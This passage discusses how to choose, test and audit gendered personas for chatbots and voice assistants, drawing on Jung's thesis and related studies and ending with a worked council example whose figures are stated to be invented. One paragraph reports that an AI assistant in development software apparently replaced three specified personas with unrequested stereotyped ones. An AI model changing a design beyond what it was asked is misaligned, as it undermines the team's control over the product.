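The studies by Feuer and by Garza and colleagues are therefore compatible with an effect that would matter across a whole population, but they don't make it likely. Even a small effect looks large when multiplied by 100 million, and the true effect could be zero. It could also go the other way if, for instance, years of dealing with a capable female-voiced assistant made people think better of women's abilities.

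The case for precaution is stronger where avoiding the stereotype has few drawbacks. A company can stop a female-voiced assistant from apologising for a user's insults without making it worse at anything, and the experiments with Sara suggest that onlookers would find a reasoned reply more credible than a refusal. Removing a security robot's male voice is harder to justify, because customers might then refuse to buy the robot and the benefit is just as uncertain. Delay is less dangerous here than in many arguments for precaution, because a company can change a voice with a software update, although any associations users have already formed may persist after the change.

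Some critics would object to a servile female persona even if it changed nobody's behaviour. They may think it demeans women, as an insulting advertisement does even if nobody acts on it. Experiments on spillover can't refute that objection, because it isn't a prediction about users. But it is a moral judgement, and anyone who makes it needs to defend it without relying on a causal claim that researchers have yet to establish.

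## How to choose and test an assistant's persona

Design teams have to choose a persona, or decide not to have one, before researchers know whether stereotyped agents cause harm. Jung (2022), in *Ethics, Gender, and Metaphor*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, explains why this is hard by dividing the problem into three layers. The interactional layer is how pleasant and engaging the conversation is. The goal layer is whether the agent helps users do what they came to do. The societal layer is how such agents affect beliefs about men and women.

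A team can measure the first two layers in a single session. The third takes much longer to appear and involves people who never use the product. The layers can also conflict. For example, a female voice might please users, make no difference to the task and still reinforce a stereotype.

Jung compares two ways of resolving such conflicts. Utilitarians choose whatever does the most good, and Jung thinks this tends to favour stereotypical agents. For example, Jung suggests that an agent directing people out of a burning building should be male, because people find male agents more authoritative. *Gender Choices of Conversational Agent* (Jung, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example, but the research it cites concerned first impressions of health-advice characters. That research doesn't show that people leave a building faster when the voice is male. The comparison is also a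 little unfair to utilitarians, who would have to count any harm to women as well as the benefit to users.

Jung prefers dialogical ethics, in which the people a decision affects look for the answer together in a fair conversation. Designers would invite users, ethicists and critics of stereotyped agents, make sure everyone could speak, and continue the discussion after launch. Jung's model is moral case deliberation, a structured discussion that some Dutch healthcare institutions use for difficult decisions. A mixed design team is not enough. Jung cites a virtual city of Amsterdam whose main founder was a woman and whose organisers tried to recruit a mixed team, but only 9% of the people it attracted were women.

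Jung concedes that the proposal is still theoretical. Its biggest gap is what to do when people keep disagreeing, as they probably will. *Conversational Assistants and Gender Stereotypes* reports on a workshop about people's ideal voice assistant that produced no clear consensus. Even if a team never agrees on the right voice, it may still be able to use the conversation to agree, before any testing, on what to measure and how much task success it would give up to avoid a stereotype.

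### Which preferences to follow

Suppose that some users of a telephone assistant ask for clearer speech, and just as many ask for a woman who never contradicts them. A survey would give the two requests equal weight, but clearer speech deserves more because it helps people complete the task, has no downside for anyone else, and is possible in any voice.

The second request combines several wishes. Users may want patience, politeness or a familiar kind of voice, and the team can provide each of these separately. Deference makes the service worse whenever the user is wrong, for example about a deadline. The wish for the helper to be a woman may also rest on a belief about who should serve whom, which gives even women who never call the service a reason to object. The team should ask users why they want each feature and check whether a less troubling design would satisfy them.

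Users can have good reasons to prefer an assistant of a particular gender. A woman reporting domestic violence by a man may find it easier to talk to a female voice. Designers can offer her that voice without making it the default for everyone.

Supporters of matching can object that designers who ask for reasons are overruling users to prevent a harm nobody has demonstrated. This objection is weak for deference, because deference makes the advice less accurate, and that is enough reason for a team to reject it.

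### The order of choices

Designers should decide on gender late, because earlier choices may make it unnecessary. They can start with a plain version that has no human name, face or backstory, and add a persona only if that version falls short. They need an especially good reason to add a face, because people in a study by Han and colleagues made gendered judgements about AI managers when they saw a face but not when they read a description. Supporters of neutral agents would stop at the plain version if it worked, while supporters of matching would add a persona sooner, especially to a robot that customers might otherwise refuse to switch on.

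The next step is to list the traits the task requires, preferably as behaviour. For example, "asks about debts without blaming the user" is easier to write and test than "warm".

The team can then test whether the assistant's manner alone conveys those traits. Jung's pilot study suggests that a short description of the agent's role may create much of users' impression of it. In the study, 92 Americans rated nine profiles of a shopping chatbot for warmth and competence. Each profile combined a female, male or androgynous name and face (Emma, Tom or Jamie) with one of three descriptions: "trained professional", "shrewd sales executive" or "middle schooler".

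The description explained about 66% of the variation in competence not explained by other factors, while gender had no significant effect. For warmth, gender explained about 6%, with Emma the warmest. The description explained far more, either 53% as the thesis reports or 32% as implied by the test statistic printed beside it.

However, this comparison favours the descriptions, because "shrewd" is close to an insult and a middle schooler is an odd choice of shop assistant, whereas the faces differed mainly in their hair. Participants also never used the chatbot. "Trained professional" scored highest on both warmth and competence, averaged across the three faces, so designers may not need to give a chatbot a woman's name to make it seem warm.

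Claiming expertise carries a risk. Jung reports that Khadpe and colleagues found that descriptions suggesting high competence attracted new users but made people less willing to adopt the agent or cooperate with it. Jung recommends telling users early what the system can do.

Leaving out a human name is a simple way to reduce gender cues. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) reports that people used "it" for Google Assistant more often than they did for its rivals, even though it had a female voice by default and gave the most humanlike replies. The likely reason is that it doesn't have a human name.

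The three views differ most on the default persona. Supporters of matching would use the stereotypical persona, and supporters of neutrality would use the plain one. Those who want to go against the stereotype could follow the suggestion in *Alexa, Google, Siri* to make agents in servile roles male by default. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) mentions that assistants could instead pick a voice at random or switch between voices. Random voices would spread both genders across every job, but the team would have to change the name and wording too, because voice is only one cue to gender.

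Finally, the team decides what users can change. Speed, length, formality and voice are good candidates, ideally as separate settings, so that someone who wants a gentler assistant doesn't have to choose a female one. Users should not be able to stop the agent from correcting their mistakes.

### Auditing the whole range

A company can make a sensible choice for every agent and still end up with female helpers and male experts. Suppose six teams each build one agent, and 55% of users prefer the stereotypical persona in each case. If every team follows its majority, all six agents will be stereotypical even though nearly half of users wanted something else each time, and no single team would notice the pattern.

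Jung describes a Japanese telephone brokerage that used a recorded female voice to give callers information about shares, then switched to a male voice for the purchase. Each voice matched local ideas about which gender did that part of the job.

The audit can be a spreadsheet with a row for each agent. Each row should record the agent's job, name and voice, the gender users perceive, whether it gives or takes instructions, and how many people use it. The number of users matters because a female expert that few people use does little to balance a female helper with millions of users.

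The company's own descriptions of the assistant belong in the audit too. In 2017, Samsung described the male and female voices of its assistant Bixby in stereotypical terms, then quickly removed the descriptions. An audit of the voices alone might have missed these stereotypes.

Auditors also need to check the live product, because it may differ from the approved design. Brennan and Cheong built a research assistant with six personas and later moved it to new development software. Three personas disappeared, and three that nobody had specified took their place, apparently written by an AI assistant in the software. Several of the new ones paired an ethnically recognisable name with a stereotyped role, such as an East Asian name for a technology critic, and an audit limited to gender would have missed these pairings.

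If the audit finds a pattern, the company can start by switching the gender of the agents whose gender makes no measurable difference to how well they work. It doesn't have to switch every agent.

### Checking that the cues work

The team needs to know how users perceive a persona before testing whether it helps. Researchers often skip this step. *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 papers that measured how people perceived an agent's gender, and excluded 54 that varied the gender without measuring how people perceived it.

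Separate scales for masculinity and femininity distinguish an agent with no apparent gender, which scores low on both, from one with a strong mixture of both, which scores high on both. On a single scale from masculine to feminine, each can score in the middle. An open question about whether the agent had a gender lets people answer "no", but it also makes them think about gender, so it should come after the other ratings. The pronouns people use for the agent in their comments are a useful clue that doesn't require asking about gender.

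A company that sells in several countries should repeat the check in each one. Seaborn and colleagues note that people may see the robot Pepper as a boy in Japan and as a woman in the West.

Designers should also check how users perceive an assistant's manner. Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, made four synthetic voices from recordings of an introverted and an extroverted speaker of each gender. Each of 388 students heard two voices of the same gender read the same passage of nearly five minutes and rated how extroverted each one seemed. Their ratings distinguished the two female voices but not the two male ones.

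The published statistics for the first voice each student heard can be used to compare random pairs of students, one for each female voice. The same voice would get the higher extroversion rating in about 83% of such pairs, counting ties as half. For the male voices the figure is 49%, which is about chance. Yet the men who supplied the recordings differed more in personality than the women did (1 and 7 on a seven-point extroversion scale, compared with 2.35 and 7), so recording a reserved speaker doesn't guarantee that the agent will sound reserved.

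Hackney and colleagues used only one voice for each combination, so their results don't establish that only female voices convey personality. The introverted man had a noticeable accent from the southern United States, which may have affected his ratings. The students all came from a single computing course, and their ratings of the second voice depended on how they had rated the first. A design team should therefore use several voices for each manner and compare ratings from people who have not yet heard another version.

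The team can check the agent's behaviour without recruiting participants. Brennan and Cheong propose changing only the gender cue in an agent's instructions and giving both versions the same prompts. They separate style, which is how an agent sounds, from stance, which includes what it recommends and when it disagrees. If "Anna" gives in to mistaken users more often than "Adam" does, the stereotype has affected the agent's stance. The team should run each prompt several times, in a new conversation each time, because a model's answers vary.

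### A worked example

Suppose a local council is building two chatbots. One advises people on claiming benefits, a role users associate with women, and the other fixes problems with the council's website, a role they associate with men. The council compares three pairs of personas. The matched pair has a female adviser and a male troubleshooter, the reversed pair swaps the genders, and the neutral pair has no names or faces. All three pairs have the same knowledge and manner.

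One group of people sees every version and picks a favourite for each job. Another 2,400 people, 800 for each pair of chatbots, use both over three months. The council records whether they complete a standard task with each chatbot, and measures their stereotypes about human workers before and after. The stereotype score is the sum of two measures: how much better suited they think men are than women to technical support, and how much better suited they think women are than men to advising on benefits. All the results below are invented.

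| Invented result | Layer | Matched | Reversed | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, benefits adviser | Interactional | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| First choice, troubleshooter | Interactional | 46% | 19% | 35% |
| Task success, benefits adviser | Goal | 82% | 76% | 81% |
| Task success, troubleshooter | Goal | 74% | 75% | 74% |
| Change in stereotype score | Societal | +0.05 | −0.12 | −0.02 |

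A supporter of matching would choose the matched pair because it is the most popular for both jobs, no other pair does clearly better at either task, and the 0.05 rise in the stereotype score is small enough to be due to chance.

The last row gives a reason to cast against type. The reversed pair's stereotype score fell by 0.17 points relative to the matched pair's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.29 if individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.2. But with the male adviser, six fewer people in every hundred complete their task, and some of them may miss money they need. The female troubleshooter causes no such drop, so the sensible way to cast against type would be to keep her and pair her with a neutral adviser. The council would have to test that pair separately, since the figures don't show which of the two reversed agents reduced the stereotypes.

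Supporters of neutrality would choose the neutral pair, which does about as well as the matched pair on both tasks. They couldn't claim that it reduces stereotypes, because the difference of 0.07 between the two pairs could easily be due to chance.

Those who favour choice would probably make the neutral pair the default and offer the others as options. The first two rows suggest that, of the people who prefer a gendered agent, nearly three-quarters would pick the female adviser and 71% the male troubleshooter, so their choices would partly recreate the matched pair.

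On these figures, the neutral pair is the best default for a council. Claimants can't go elsewhere, so which agent they choose first matters less than whether they complete the claim. A company selling technical support has more reason to choose the matched pair, because customers who dislike its agent can go to a rival. It should still check whether they do, since 35% of people chose the neutral troubleshooter first, and that agent solved as many problems as the male one.

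### How a test can mislead

If the council had asked only for first impressions, it would have seen only the top two rows and chosen the matched pair. People can also overestimate, before use, how much they will like a non-stereotypical voice. Jung cites a study by Lopatovska and colleagues in which nearly half the participants said beforehand that they would prefer a gender-ambiguous voice, but that voice was the least accepted once they had used it. A test that ends after one session can also miss the point at which many people leave. Jung cites Bloomberg figures showing that between 15% and 25% of new Alexa users gave up on the device in their second week.

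High trust can also be misleading, because users may trust an agent that is wrong. Jung planned a follow-up experiment in which a shopping chatbot gives each person one correct and one incorrect recommendation. The council could copy this experiment and prefer the persona whose users accept good advice and question bad advice.

Testing one agent at a time causes a different error. A team that tested only the benefits adviser would see the female version do six points better and might decide to make all its agents female, even though the gap for the troubleshooter is only one point.

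A null result from a small sample does not prove that a persona is safe, though it is tempting to treat it as proof. If the council had tested only 50 people per version and found the same one-point gap between the neutral and female advisers, the 95% confidence interval would run from 16 points worse for the neutral adviser to 14 points better. For about one claimant in six, the neutral adviser might be failing where the female one would have helped. With 800 people per version, the interval runs from about five points worse to three points better.

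The council should use the discussion Jung recommends to decide whether five points is acceptable, before anyone sees the results. It should also publish the confidence interval for the stereotype score, so that others can see how large an effect the trial could have missed.
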